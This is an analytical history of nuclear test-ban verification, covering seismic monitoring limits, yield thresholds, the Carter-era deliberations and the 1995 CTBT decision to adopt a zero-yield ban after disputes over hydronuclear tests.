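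In December 1977 the Chiefs gave two reasons for the level they preferred, which is blacked out. It was about the smallest yield the United States could verify unless the Soviets took exceptional measures to evade detection. It also roughly suited American tests of how well weapons and equipment withstood nuclear explosions. The match may have been a coincidence, but the Chiefs' belief that the country had to keep testing did not depend on verification. They also suggested leaving the number blank in a draft definition of a nuclear explosion because "kiloton" levels were politically sensitive.

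When the Special Coordination Committee met on 12 June 1978, Carter's aide David Aaron reminded the members that the president had ruled out kiloton-level testing and that they could discuss only explosions from a few pounds to a few hundred tons. The committee agreed to propose 12 to 15 single seismic stations on Soviet soil rather than arrays, which were expensive and slow to install. The Joint Chiefs protested that this network would make a zero-yield ban "essentially unverifiable", but a few days later they accepted that they had been overruled.

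Better monitoring might not have won them over. At a meeting of the Special Coordination Committee (1978) that May, General David Jones had objected to a ban both because of verification and because the directors of the weapons laboratories did not think they could keep enough confidence in the stockpile without testing. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, attributes the failure of Carter's effort to the collapse of détente and to opposition within the government.

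The 1977 working group had also considered lowering the existing cap to about 75 kilotons, perhaps with further scheduled reductions towards a very low threshold or a complete ban. A 75-kiloton cap would still have let the United States finish much of its programme to modernise tactical weapons. The proposal was safer to verify than a moratorium, but the cap would have been far above the lowest level that monitors could check.

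### Decoupling

Monitors could not promise to verify a ban down to the smallest explosion they could detect, mainly because a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and cracks the surrounding rock. In a large enough cavity, the force spreads over so much wall that the rock flexes without breaking, and much less energy goes into seismic waves.

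According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary*, the low-frequency signal of a fully decoupled, or muffled, explosion may be 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary one (about 1.8 magnitude units). At high frequencies the signal is probably only 7 to 10 times weaker (0.8 to 1 unit), which gave seismologists a strong reason to record them. Some argued that high-frequency stations inside the Soviet Union could identify even muffled tests below one kiloton. Others thought the evidence too limited, since most of it came from the United States and the area around one Soviet test site.

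The office did not consider decoupling a credible way to hide a test above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly build a large and strong enough cavity. Even if someone did, monitors would have a good chance of detecting the explosion. Some experts put that limit at 5 kilotons. Decoupling a test of a few kilotons would be difficult and expensive, with no assurance that it would stay hidden, though a few small tests might still go unidentified.

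Monitors had also worried that a tester might hide an explosion behind the signal of an earthquake, but by 1988 this worried them less. Instruments in Norway had recorded a Soviet test of about half a kiloton a little over a minute after a large earthquake. The earthquake hid the test in the usual low-frequency recording, but the explosion stood out when analysts filtered the same record for higher frequencies.

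### What monitors could verify at each yield

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment examined how low a test limit could be and still be verified if the Soviet Union tried to cheat. Its answer depended on what rights the monitors had.

| Yield | What monitors could do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Verify with high confidence; no evasion method was credible | Stations outside the Soviet Union and other national means, such as satellites; stations inside would improve yield estimates |
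| From 1 or 2 up to 10 kilotons | Verify a cap of about 5 kilotons, in the view of most experts; individual estimates ran from 1 to 10 | A high-quality network inside the Soviet Union, rules on large chemical blasts, and strict limits on test conditions |
| Below 1 or 2 kilotons | Perhaps detect muffled tests, but not confidently identify them | An extensive internal network and better identification methods |
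| Any yield (a complete ban) | Verify down to some very low level, but never to zero | A political judgment that the benefits outweigh the risk of undetected tests |

The Livermore weapons laboratory had reached similar technical conclusions. Willard Hannon of Livermore wrote in *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* (1985) that even extensive seismic networks inside a country could not ensure that monitors would identify every explosion. He left the decision about how much risk was acceptable to political and military judgment. Another Livermore paper, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could give absolute assurance about very small explosions. Few treaties of any kind could be verified with absolute assurance.

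Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Scientific American, 1982) that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme efforts at evasion. They disagreed with the Livermore scientists partly about seismology and partly about how much certainty a treaty needs.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the two countries could proceed despite disagreement among experts by starting with a 10-kiloton cap, which existing methods could monitor, and installing a network designed to work down to 1 or 2 kilotons. After some years of operation, seismologists would know how well waves travelled through Soviet rock and how noisy the stations were. The countries could then lower the cap to whatever level had proved verifiable, and periodic reviews would allow further reductions.

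### One kiloton and a yearly quota

Congress had already begun to push for a lower cap. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union also stopped such tests and cooperated on seismic stations inside its territory. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure. The House passed it again in May 1987, while senators from both parties introduced a version with more detailed verification rules and a small quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

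Von Hippel and colleagues argued for such a treaty that autumn, proposing a cap of about one kiloton with an exception for roughly one test a year at 5 to 15 kilotons. Their monitoring assumptions were close to the more optimistic views in the Office of Technology Assessment's study. They thought 25 to 30 stations in each country, with high-frequency instruments, might identify muffled tests even below one kiloton. Carter's committee had settled for about half as many stations.

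The quota was a response to the weapons laboratories, which said they needed to test old warheads. Officials reported that more than a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that testing had helped to find or correct three-quarters of them. But between 1970 and 1985 the United States carried out only eight tests to correct defects in stockpiled weapons. The proposal assumed that about as many more had been used to assess how serious suspected defects were. Together these came to about one test a year, out of a total of roughly 20 a year. Almost all the problems concerned the fission trigger, so a reliability test did not need the full yield of a hydrogen bomb.

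They expected a strict one-kiloton cap to prevent the development of new types of weapon with yields above a few kilotons. A government that used the yearly exception to develop weapons might make slow progress on designs of up to perhaps 30 kilotons. Even a modest improvement to an existing warhead usually took about ten tests, so it would take a decade at one test a year.

The authors had no access to secret weapons research, but reviewers assured them that it did not invalidate their basic conclusions. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary and a former director of Livermore, moved towards a similar position. In 1986 he endorsed a 5-kiloton cap. The next year he said he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kilotons and a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons on the rest.

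### Who gains from an unverifiable ban?

The argument for putting the cap at the lowest verifiable level has three steps:

1. A rule that nobody can check gives an advantage to countries that cheat.
2. Monitors can check for explosions down to some yield, but not below it.
3. The legal limit therefore belongs at that yield.

The Joint Chiefs were the most forceful in arguing that if the Soviets secretly tested below the threshold while the Americans stopped, Soviet designers would keep their skills and perhaps produce new warheads, while American designers would lose their skills. The 1977 working group shared some of this concern. It thought the Soviet government could keep its weapons scientists at work during a ban, if necessary by conscripting them, more easily than the American government could.

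A government gains much from cheating, though, only if its hidden tests are useful and none of them is caught. If a new warhead takes ten tests and monitors have a 30 percent chance of identifying each one, they have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one, as long as the chances are independent. A government that wants only to check one old weapon runs a much smaller risk, but it also gains much less.

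Arguing for a cap on the grounds that small tests are useful also has a problem. If secret 2-kiloton tests would give the Soviet Union an important advantage, legal ones would give both countries new weapons. If such tests are not very useful, an undetected violation of a complete ban does not matter much.

The Chiefs could answer that they were worried about inequality, and that a cap would let both countries do what one might otherwise do in secret. That is reasonable if the treaty is mainly meant to keep two rivals level. It is a much weaker argument if the treaty is meant to stop the development of new weapons or persuade other countries not to build them, which was much of why Carter wanted a ban.

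### A verifiable level that moves

The smallest yield that monitors can verify depends partly on how many seismic stations they have, so it would have changed with the treaty negotiations. In early 1978 American officials were working with a figure of 20 stations inside the Soviet Union. Defence officials thought 20 was probably safe as a negotiating position but had found no authoritative technical analysis to support it. By June the committee had reduced the figure to 12 to 15. By September 1979, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United States was asking for ten within two years of the treaty taking effect.

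*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the institutions responsible for judging whether test limits were verifiable themselves opposed further limits. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for their lack of Soviet data. A year later it told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX measurements "would serve no practical purpose".

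Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban and was one of von Hippel's co-authors, so he had a stake too. But some on the other side said much the same. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post responsible for nuclear arms control, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The method cannot find hidden tests, so time spent on it helped to delay a complete ban.

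If the legal limit is set at the lowest level that can be verified, a government that wants a high cap has a reason to keep that level high by refusing monitoring stations or demanding near-certainty in verification. The Office of Technology Assessment's plan partly avoids this problem because the parties to the treaty would install the better network before they had to agree on the lower cap.

### From a verifiable level to a legal limit

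Even if everyone agreed on the verifiable level, a cap set there would require monitors to measure small explosions as well as identify them, and yield estimates are least certain at that size.

Most experts thought a good internal network could monitor a 5-kiloton cap. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1.5, monitors who want to avoid false accusations should raise the alarm only above 7.5 kilotons, and they will reliably catch cheating only from about 11. If the factor is 2, those figures rise to 10 and 20. American tests were especially common between 5 and 15 kilotons, probably because designers were testing fission triggers. With a 5-kiloton cap in force, a tester could carry out many of these tests without a monitor being able to prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that drafters may want to choose a higher cap if especially significant tests fall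 just above the lower one.

Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledged that a low cap could cause serious compliance disputes, and they wanted the treaty to include monitoring systems and restrictions on test conditions. But disputes also depend on how much the two governments trust each other, as the American test of August 1988 showed. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX, the method the United States had promoted as more accurate, measured the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons. Soviet seismologists put it at 140, the planned yield. The State Department said the test had kept to the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS joked about an American "violation". A few years earlier, the US government might have included similar readings from a Soviet test in a report to Congress.

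A cap also implies that tests below it are acceptable. The 1977 working group considered defining a nuclear test so that some small explosions would remain legal. It said that if the definition allowed the larger yields under consideration, the treaty should be called a threshold ban, and the knowledge that testing was continuing would reduce the treaty's influence on other countries.

A cap can also permit a lot of testing. Between 1963 and early 1977 the United States conducted more than 480 underground weapons tests, about 300 of them below 10 kilotons. A 10-kiloton cap, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered the easiest to verify, would have allowed roughly three in five of all these tests.

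Supporters of a low cap could reply that it would stop the most important tests. Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 1977 that tests below "five or ten kilotons" could do little to improve, as opposed to maintain, the country's strategic position. Von Hippel and colleagues agreed that a one-kiloton cap would keep most of the benefits of a ban, but admitted that it would leave room for exotic new weapons below a kiloton. Designers could also study physics that would help them build larger weapons if the treaty collapsed. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted to allow only releases of nuclear energy small enough to take place safely in a permanently occupied building. That limit was far below what seismologists could check, so its advocates would have had to persuade people either that other methods could detect violations or that tests so small did not matter.

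Finally, a cap based on monitoring becomes out of date as monitoring improves. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed reviewing the cap regularly and lowering it. But both governments have to agree each time, and a country that opposes further limits can always ask for more experience with the current one first. When George H. W. Bush sent the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate in 1990, his administration said that an unspecified period of implementation would have to pass before it could consider further restrictions. By 1993, according to van der Vink and Paine, American and Russian scientists had 11 seismic stations operating across the former Soviet Union and were installing seven more. The legal limit was still 150 kilotons, and the 1992 law that restricted American testing had not changed it.

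## Hydronuclear tests and the choice of zero yield

The five declared nuclear powers disagreed over what counts as a nuclear explosion for most of the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the Conference on Disarmament held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all wanted to allow some very small tests but could not agree on how small. In August 1995 France and the United States instead accepted "zero yield", which bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, whatever its size.

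### What counts as a nuclear explosion

When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes, on average, fewer than one more, the reaction dies out and the material is subcritical. If each causes exactly one more, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows, as in a bomb, and the material is supercritical.

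Nuclear energy can be released without an explosion. American officials wanted to permit experiments that released up to the energy of four pounds of TNT. That is about 7.6 million joules, roughly what a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in an hour. A large power reactor produces that much heat every 2.5 thousandths of a second.

Speed does not distinguish a nuclear explosion from other chain reactions either. Researchers use pulsed reactors to produce short, intense bursts of radiation. The chain reaction grows briefly, as it does in a bomb, but stops when the fuel heats up, and the reactor can be used again.

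In a subcritical experiment, by contrast, scientists use conventional explosives to put plutonium under sudden pressure and study how the metal behaves. Some nuclei split, but the chain reaction dies out, so the only explosion is the chemical one.

In laser fusion, powerful beams heat a tiny pellet until some of its nuclei fuse and the pellet flies apart. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most countries to make nuclear explosive devices, so in 1975 American officials had to address whether the ban covered laser fusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, a copy of the US government's analysis of the CTBT, quotes their statement, which excluded reactions in millimetre-sized pellets from the ban as long as a suitable vessel contained the energy without being destroyed. This condition is close to Richard Garwin's idea of allowing only releases small enough to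 take place in an occupied building.

Hydronuclear experiments are the hardest case. Scientists set off conventional explosives around a modified weapon assembly, and a chain reaction begins to grow, but the explosives release far more energy than the nuclear material does. (The metal flows like a liquid under the pressure, hence "hydro".) Cochran and Paine (1995) write in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, that these experiments have no internationally accepted definition. They explain that the nuclear energy may melt the core but is too small to make it explode like a bomb. By that description, a hydronuclear experiment is not an explosion, although it uses a modified bomb and begins the same chain reaction, which stops early.

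| Activity | What the chain reaction does | Under the zero-yield reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | None takes place | Allowed |
| Subcritical experiment | Dies out | Allowed |
| Laser fusion | None; nuclei fuse in a pellet inside a vessel | Allowed |
| Power reactor | Continues at a steady rate | Allowed |
| Pulsed reactor | Grows briefly in a reactor that survives | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiment | Grows briefly in a weapon assembly | Banned |
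| Ordinary weapon test | Grows until the material blows apart | Banned |

No single measurement separates the allowed activities from the banned ones. In practice, the line depends on both a physical condition (whether the chain reaction grows) and the equipment (whether explosives drive the material together).

Cochran and Paine tried to put this into treaty language. Their draft would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by deliberately compressing or assembling nuclear material with chemical explosives. This would have covered hydronuclear experiments but not reactors or lasers. Read literally, it would also have covered subcritical experiments, because some nuclei always split in them. An optional phrase exempting releases below "X grams" would have solved that problem by reintroducing a numerical limit.

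### What hydronuclear tests were for

The best-known use of hydronuclear tests was to check warhead safety. American designers call a warhead "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its conventional explosive at a single point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. The four-pound limit that American negotiators proposed came from this rule. Both this limit and the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 had little to do with what foreign instruments could measure.

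Supporters said the experiments would also let scientists check the computer programs that predict how weapons behave, or test an ageing warhead against earlier results. Scientists would also stay in practice, and might learn how to disable a terrorist's bomb. The United States had carried out many such experiments at its Los Alamos laboratory during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and others at Livermore, so at least one government had already treated very small yields as compatible with a halt in testing. Russian sources told Cochran and Paine's organisation of numerous Soviet experiments with yields below 100 kilograms.

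Cochran and Paine, who wanted hydronuclear tests banned, thought the benefits were marginal. Technicians could take warheads apart, inspect them and X-ray them to find any deterioration serious enough to affect a hydronuclear test. Livermore experts put the error in the key measurement at 10 percent or worse. The United States had already established the safety of the warheads it meant to keep.

They also pointed out that testers aiming for four pounds sometimes overshot by tens or hundreds of tons, as in some of the 88 safety tests that the United States had recently acknowledged. An overshoot of 10 tons is more than 5,000 times the intended limit, whereas testers working near 150 kilotons had worried about missing by 10 percent.

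The two authors disagreed with the weapons laboratories most about the risk of proliferation. They thought hydronuclear tests could give a new nuclear state some help, although it would not need them to build a first bomb. They said the help would be significant at yields of tens of tons, and that a permitted test programme would also let established powers prepare new designs for use once they left the treaty.

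### A treaty without a definition

Article I of the CTBT, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), obliges each member "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Australia proposed this wording, modelled on the 1963 treaty, to the conference in March 1995. The words "any other nuclear explosion" rule out explosions for civil engineering, which China wanted the treaty to allow until the last months of the talks. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion".

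The American government decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to its analysis of the treaty. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes instead that the United States, Russia, Britain and France avoided a definition so that they could go on testing at low yields. Johnson had campaigned against testing for Greenpeace before she reported on the talks, but the chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, describes much the same arrangement.

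In an oral history interview published by the American association ADST, Ledogar says the five powers began private talks alongside the main negotiation. They were content to let the larger conference discuss what the treaty would ban, while they tried to agree among themselves on what it would not ban, which they called "activities not prohibited". All five meant to keep their weapons, and Ledogar recalls his British colleague saying that the treaty was about "banning the bang and not banning the bomb".

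Cochran and Paine reported in April 1995 that the five hoped to give this private list legal force by having the conference chairman read it into the negotiating record at a suitable moment, as the authoritative interpretation of the treaty. But if other governments objected when he read it out, the interpretation would not bind them.

In June 1995, India instead proposed a written definition, adapted from Cochran and Paine's. Australian, British and German diplomats ridiculed it. Johnson explains that it would have permitted engineering explosions, which India said it opposed, and banned laser-fusion research, which India wanted to pursue. India offered to revise the text, but Western governments preferred to keep the Australian wording and agree on how to interpret it.

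### Five powers and their preferred limits

None of the five nuclear-weapon states announced its preferred limit in the open negotiations, so the figures come from people who took part in the private talks or followed them.

| Country | Reported limit | Compared with the American limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds (1.8 kg) | Same | Its own safety rule for warheads |
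| Britain | About 45 kg | 25 times | Checking the safety and reliability of its weapons |
| Russia | 10 tons | About 5,500 times | It could learn little from smaller tests |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | About 55,000 to 165,000 times | It had not yet perfected simulations to replace testing |
| China | No release of nuclear energy, or perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | None, or about 275,000 times | It feared that it lacked the technology for very small tests |

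These are Johnson's figures. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the talks, gives nearly the same ones, with 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain and "hundreds of tons" for China, but it is not an independent check because Johnson co-founded the institute. Ledogar, who took part in the private talks, remembers four or five pounds for the United States, 10 tons for Russia and, at one point, 200 tons for France. Cochran and Paine put France at 100 to 200 tons. The American, Russian and French figures are therefore fairly reliable, while the British and Chinese ones depend on outside observers.

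Britain's own figure was in kilograms, far below the Russian and French ones. But in mid-1995, press reports and campaigners revealed that the British government supported the American military's attempt to obtain a 500-ton limit. This may be why some accounts group Britain with the countries that wanted larger tests.

Britain and France had also asked for a separate exception allowing a safety test in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years. The larger nuclear powers opposed a routine exception because nobody could verify that such tests were only for safety. Non-aligned countries replied that a government that doubted a weapon's safety should scrap it. Britain and France withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995 and turned to arguing for a general threshold.

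According to Ledogar, the five could not simply adopt the American figure because Russia and China objected that a four-pound limit would allow experiments useful only to the United States. They told him that American scientists could learn something from a "whisper" of nuclear yield because they had perfected the technique around 1960, which Russian and Chinese scientists had not. China demanded a ban on any release of nuclear energy for the same reason, according to the Acronym Institute. If China could not benefit from tiny tests, it preferred that nobody carry them out.

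A yield limit high enough to be useful to all five nuclear-weapon states would have been hard for other governments to accept. In 1994 some non-nuclear governments were willing to overlook hydronuclear tests at extremely low yields if the five could agree among themselves, so a private understanding might have allowed yields of a few pounds of TNT equivalent. The five kept arguing, and by the summer of 1995 the offer was no longer open.

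### The summer of 1995

The NPT was due to lapse after 25 years in force unless its members extended it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France badly wanted a permanent extension, which the members adopted on 11 May 1995 as part of a package. The package also committed them to finishing the test ban "no later than 1996". Until then, the nuclear powers were to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing.

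China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons four days later. On 13 June Jacques Chirac, the new French president, announced that France would conduct up to eight more tests in the Pacific before signing a ban. On 18 June the American defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that the administration was considering yield limits ranging from zero to "a few pounds" to "even several hundred tons".

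In April, Cochran and Paine had written that senior American officials who favoured a 300-ton limit were waiting for the NPT conference to end before pushing for it. By June, people who had earlier wanted 1 kiloton were offering 500 tons as a compromise. Robert Bell, the White House official in charge of arms control, backed it because he thought a higher limit might end the deadlock among the five nuclear powers. Thomas Graham, who had led the American delegation at the NPT conference, said that adopting it would be "a serious breach of trust".

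Governments without nuclear weapons had less leverage after the extension, but they could still refuse to sign a test ban. On 27 June the conference finally held a general discussion of what the treaty should cover. A few days later the non-aligned countries declared that permitting any level of testing would defeat the purpose of a ban. Johnson quotes a contemporary summary of the mood, which was that the nuclear powers could no longer have both a treaty and continued testing.

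Outside the conference, Chirac's announcement provoked larger protests than the French government had expected. Shoppers in Germany, Japan and Scandinavia boycotted French goods, and news programmes showed Australians and others pouring French wine down drains. In July French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site in front of cameras. According to Graham's memoirs, Chirac complained to an aide that nobody had told him it was the 50th anniversary of Hiroshima.

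In the same weeks, American campaigners pressed Clinton for a complete ban. They collected more than 35,000 letters and messages, and 137 members of Congress, including 24 senators, signed letters to him.

### What the JASON panel found

Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, oversaw the weapons laboratories and opposed the 500-ton limit. Early in 1995 she asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether small tests would help to maintain the country's warheads. Their report is dated 3 August. According to the Congressional Record, the Energy Department released it the next day, while senators were debating James Exon's amendment to remove a programme for hydronuclear experiments.

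People often summarise the panel's conclusion as a finding that tests below 1 kiloton add little to safety. The summary by Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, distinguishes several levels of yield:

| Yield of the test | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|
| None (subcritical experiments) | Useful for understanding weapon materials, and a treaty should allow them |
| Up to 4 pounds | No persuasive case for using them to detect small changes in performance; at best they could confirm safety that the United States had no need to confirm again |
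| Up to about 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading guide to how a weapon would perform |
| Up to about 500 tons | Could add to long-term confidence, but only if testing continued indefinitely |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Might be necessary if a warhead developed a very serious fault, which the panel did not expect |

The panel therefore found some value in 500-ton tests. A future warhead might contain replacement parts made by a new process, and testing the rebuilt weapon could add confidence. But the test would have to use the rebuilt weapon itself, perhaps decades later, so a few years of testing before a complete ban would not help much. The panel said that continued testing at this level would amount to turning the CTBT into a threshold treaty. It ranked such tests below a programme of inspection, research and remanufacture, which the country would need whether or not it tested.

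An equally important finding was that a fault serious enough to require a nuclear test would probably require one above 10 kilotons, far above any limit that the five nuclear-weapon states were discussing. A right to leave the treaty would deal with such a fault better than a permanent allowance for small tests.

The panel had access to secret records and no obvious bias against the weapons programme, since it assumed that the United States would keep a credible nuclear deterrent. It also assumed that the country would design no new weapons, and it judged only American warheads. A government that wanted new designs, or that had less data from past tests, might reach a different conclusion.

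### Zero

Clinton made his decision on the evening of 10 August, ending months of what the Los Angeles Times (1995) called bickering inside his administration. France had moved slightly earlier. On 9 August a French foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on American radio that France's acceptance of the Australian wording meant zero yield and excluded hydronuclear tests.

| Date | Government | Statement |
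|---|---|---|
| 10 August 1995 | France | Tells the conference that it envisages a "truly comprehensive prohibition"; confirms on 16 August that this means true zero |
| 11 August 1995 | United States | Clinton announces that he will negotiate a "true zero yield" ban |
| 14 September 1995 | Britain | Says the treaty should permit no weapon test explosion with any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small" |
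| 23 October 1995 | Russia | Boris Yeltsin stands beside Clinton, nodding, as Clinton says that both support zero yield |
| Late March 1996 | China | Drops its own wording, since the others now read the Australian text as zero |
| 14 May 1996 | Russia | Formally accepts the Australian text, without thresholds |

Several things had pushed Clinton the same way. Johnson's 1996 account for the Acronym Institute is the most convincing because it explains why he chose zero over his own four-pound limit. China had refused the American figure and the other states could not agree, so the choice was between zero and a much higher limit. The JASON report weakened the technical case for the higher limit, and the anger over French testing showed that it would be politically damaging. The campaigners' letters also mattered, though Johnson, who had been a campaigner herself, may give them somewhat too much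 weight.

Johnson writes that during 1994 officials cited the difficulty of checking very low yields as a reason to tolerate hydronuclear experiments. From January 1995 opponents cited it as a reason to ban them, although the monitoring instruments had not changed.

Bell presented the decision to reporters on 11 August (White House (1995)), two months after he had supported 500 tons. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), Clinton linked it to a set of safeguards, the conditions on which the United States would join the treaty. A US government fact sheet, International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, describes the same list. There were six:

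- a science programme to maintain the existing warheads without testing, known as stockpile stewardship
- modern, well-funded nuclear laboratories
- a basic ability to resume testing
- research to improve the monitoring of the treaty
- continued intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes
- readiness to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical type of warhead as safe and reliable.

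The last safeguard relied on a standard treaty clause that lets a state withdraw when events threaten its "supreme interests". Clinton was saying in advance that a serious fault in an important warhead could count as such an event. France, Britain and later Russia made similar statements. The safeguards also resembled the conditions on which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty, except that the vigorous programme the Chiefs obtained this time was for research.

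Russia took longer to agree. Johnson says Russian officials were furious at the American decision. The National Security Council's *Revised CTBT Package for Davis-Mamedov* (1995) went to the agencies ten days before Yeltsin and Clinton appeared together. It contains ground rules for scientific cooperation with Russia and a draft joint statement on the treaty.

### How zero got onto the record

The Australian wording was the same before and after August 1995. Britain had said in April that it would support the text, while insisting that it should not prevent the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. The text could then be read as allowing yields of a few pounds, but by September it meant zero yield, only because governments had changed what they said about it.

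Public statements thus served the purpose that the five had planned for their private list. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent Clinton's announcement to the UN, where it became an official document, *Statement on a comprehensive test-ban treaty* (1995). According to the American analysis of Article I, the announcement made clear to all the negotiating parties which activities the United States would continue. The analysis lists computer modelling, pulsed reactors, laser fusion and subcritical experiments as examples only.

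Britain spoke of "any release of nuclear energy", while in the American analysis the treaty bans only explosions, and some permitted activities will release nuclear energy. The two statements can be reconciled because the British phrase describes test explosions. But neither government explained on that occasion where a subcritical experiment ends and a very small explosion begins.

Some non-nuclear governments had wanted a wider ban. Indonesia objected to the word "explosion" and proposed to forbid all testing of nuclear weapons, even by computer. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test. The other negotiators rejected their proposal as hard to define and expensive to verify, and the United States also objected because its safeguards required it to stay ready to test. When the American Energy Department announced a series of subcritical experiments for 1996 and 1997, non-aligned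 countries suspected that the advanced powers would carry on much as before. In *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, Evans still counts the freedom to run subcritical experiments and computer simulations among the treaty's weaknesses.

### The argument for zero

Seismologists abroad could not check compliance with either a four-pound limit or a limit of zero. When Clinton announced his decision, he acknowledged that existing systems would not detect very small tests with high confidence.

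Higher limits would have made monitoring less effective. With a cap of 500 tons and yield estimates uncertain by a factor of 2, an optimistic figure for such small explosions, monitors should report a violation only above 1 kiloton and would reliably catch cheating only from 2 kilotons. Under a limit of zero, they need only prove that the explosion was nuclear, without estimating its yield. By the 1988 estimate, they could do this from about 1 kiloton if the tester made no attempt to hide the explosion. A zero limit would therefore have let monitors prove violations between 1 and 2 kilotons that would have remained in doubt under a 500-ton cap.

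The choice between a four-pound limit and zero matters when inspectors visit a test site. If they found clear traces of a recent chain reaction in a tunnel, that would be a violation of a zero-yield treaty, whatever the size of the explosion. Under a four-pound limit they would also have to work out the yield, and the host could say that the experiment was lawful or had exceeded the limit by accident. The claim of an accident would have been plausible, because some American safety tests had yielded far more than expected.

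Legal hydronuclear tests would also have made larger ones easier to hide. For safety reasons, American scientists carried out such experiments underground at the Nevada Test Site, and the preparations could look much like those for a banned explosion. Cochran and Paine expected that a treaty allowing them would need detailed rules for observers at each active site, and that these would be slow to negotiate. JASON agreed that a low limit would require cooperative on-site monitoring, although it thought scientists could take the necessary measurements without revealing weapon designs. Checking a small limit was therefore possible, but it needed a permanent foreign presence at the test sites, which none of the five had offered.

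A zero limit also treated all five nuclear powers alike. Any other limit would have suited some countries' technology better than others', as Ledogar's talks had shown, and any dissatisfied country could have proposed a different one.

### The argument against zero

Florick (1996), in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, made the fullest case for allowing small tests. Leo Florick, an American Air Force officer who had advised the Pentagon on nuclear weapons, wrote the paper as a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He noted that American warheads were 13 years old on average and that in 2004 the average would reach 20, the age most were designed to reach. Nobody knew exactly how ageing would affect them. He argued that experiments below 1 kiloton would let the nuclear powers check their weapons responsibly without letting them develop advanced new ones.

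That last claim is doubtful. Cochran and Paine thought that tests of 100 to 200 tons would allow designers to check important parts of a new weapon. A test that gives useful information about a rebuilt warhead will often do the same for a new one, so small tests are hard to defend as both valuable for the stockpile and harmless for the arms race. The JASON panel had also studied Florick's main concern and concluded that inspection and remanufacture should come first.

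Florick's argument was stronger for other countries. The United States had the best computers and the largest record of past tests, and it could afford a replacement programme that he estimated at $70 billion over 20 years. Other nuclear powers could not match this, and he feared that their weapons might become unsafe without anyone noticing. The JASON report does not address this concern because it covered only American weapons.

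He also suspected the motives behind the decision, because the Energy Department had argued for decades that testing was essential and changed its mind when a costly new research programme became available. He says the weapons laboratories wanted to keep small tests but the department overruled them. Johnson describes the laboratories as divided, with some scientists eager for the new money. The department's interest in the funding does not discredit the JASON panel's reasoning, which others could check.

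*Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* (Spring 1995), written for the Heritage Foundation two weeks after Clinton's announcement, called the ban a major step towards a United States without nuclear weapons. Florick also expected zero yield to lead eventually to disarmament, and thought this would make the Senate reluctant to approve the treaty.

The most persistent objection was that nobody could enforce a zero-yield limit. Florick wrote that long-range sensors could not confidently detect violations below 1 kiloton, and that inspections would depend on the cooperation of governments such as North Korea's. The Joint Chiefs had earlier worried that only the Americans would really stop testing. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, raised the same concern in Senate testimony in 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He said the United States would be at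 "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection. Kudrik (1999) reported that around the same time the CIA concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance.

This objection applies to a four-pound limit as well, since a country could exceed it just as secretly. It better supports a limit of 500 tons or a kiloton, though every other nuclear power could then legally test at that level too.

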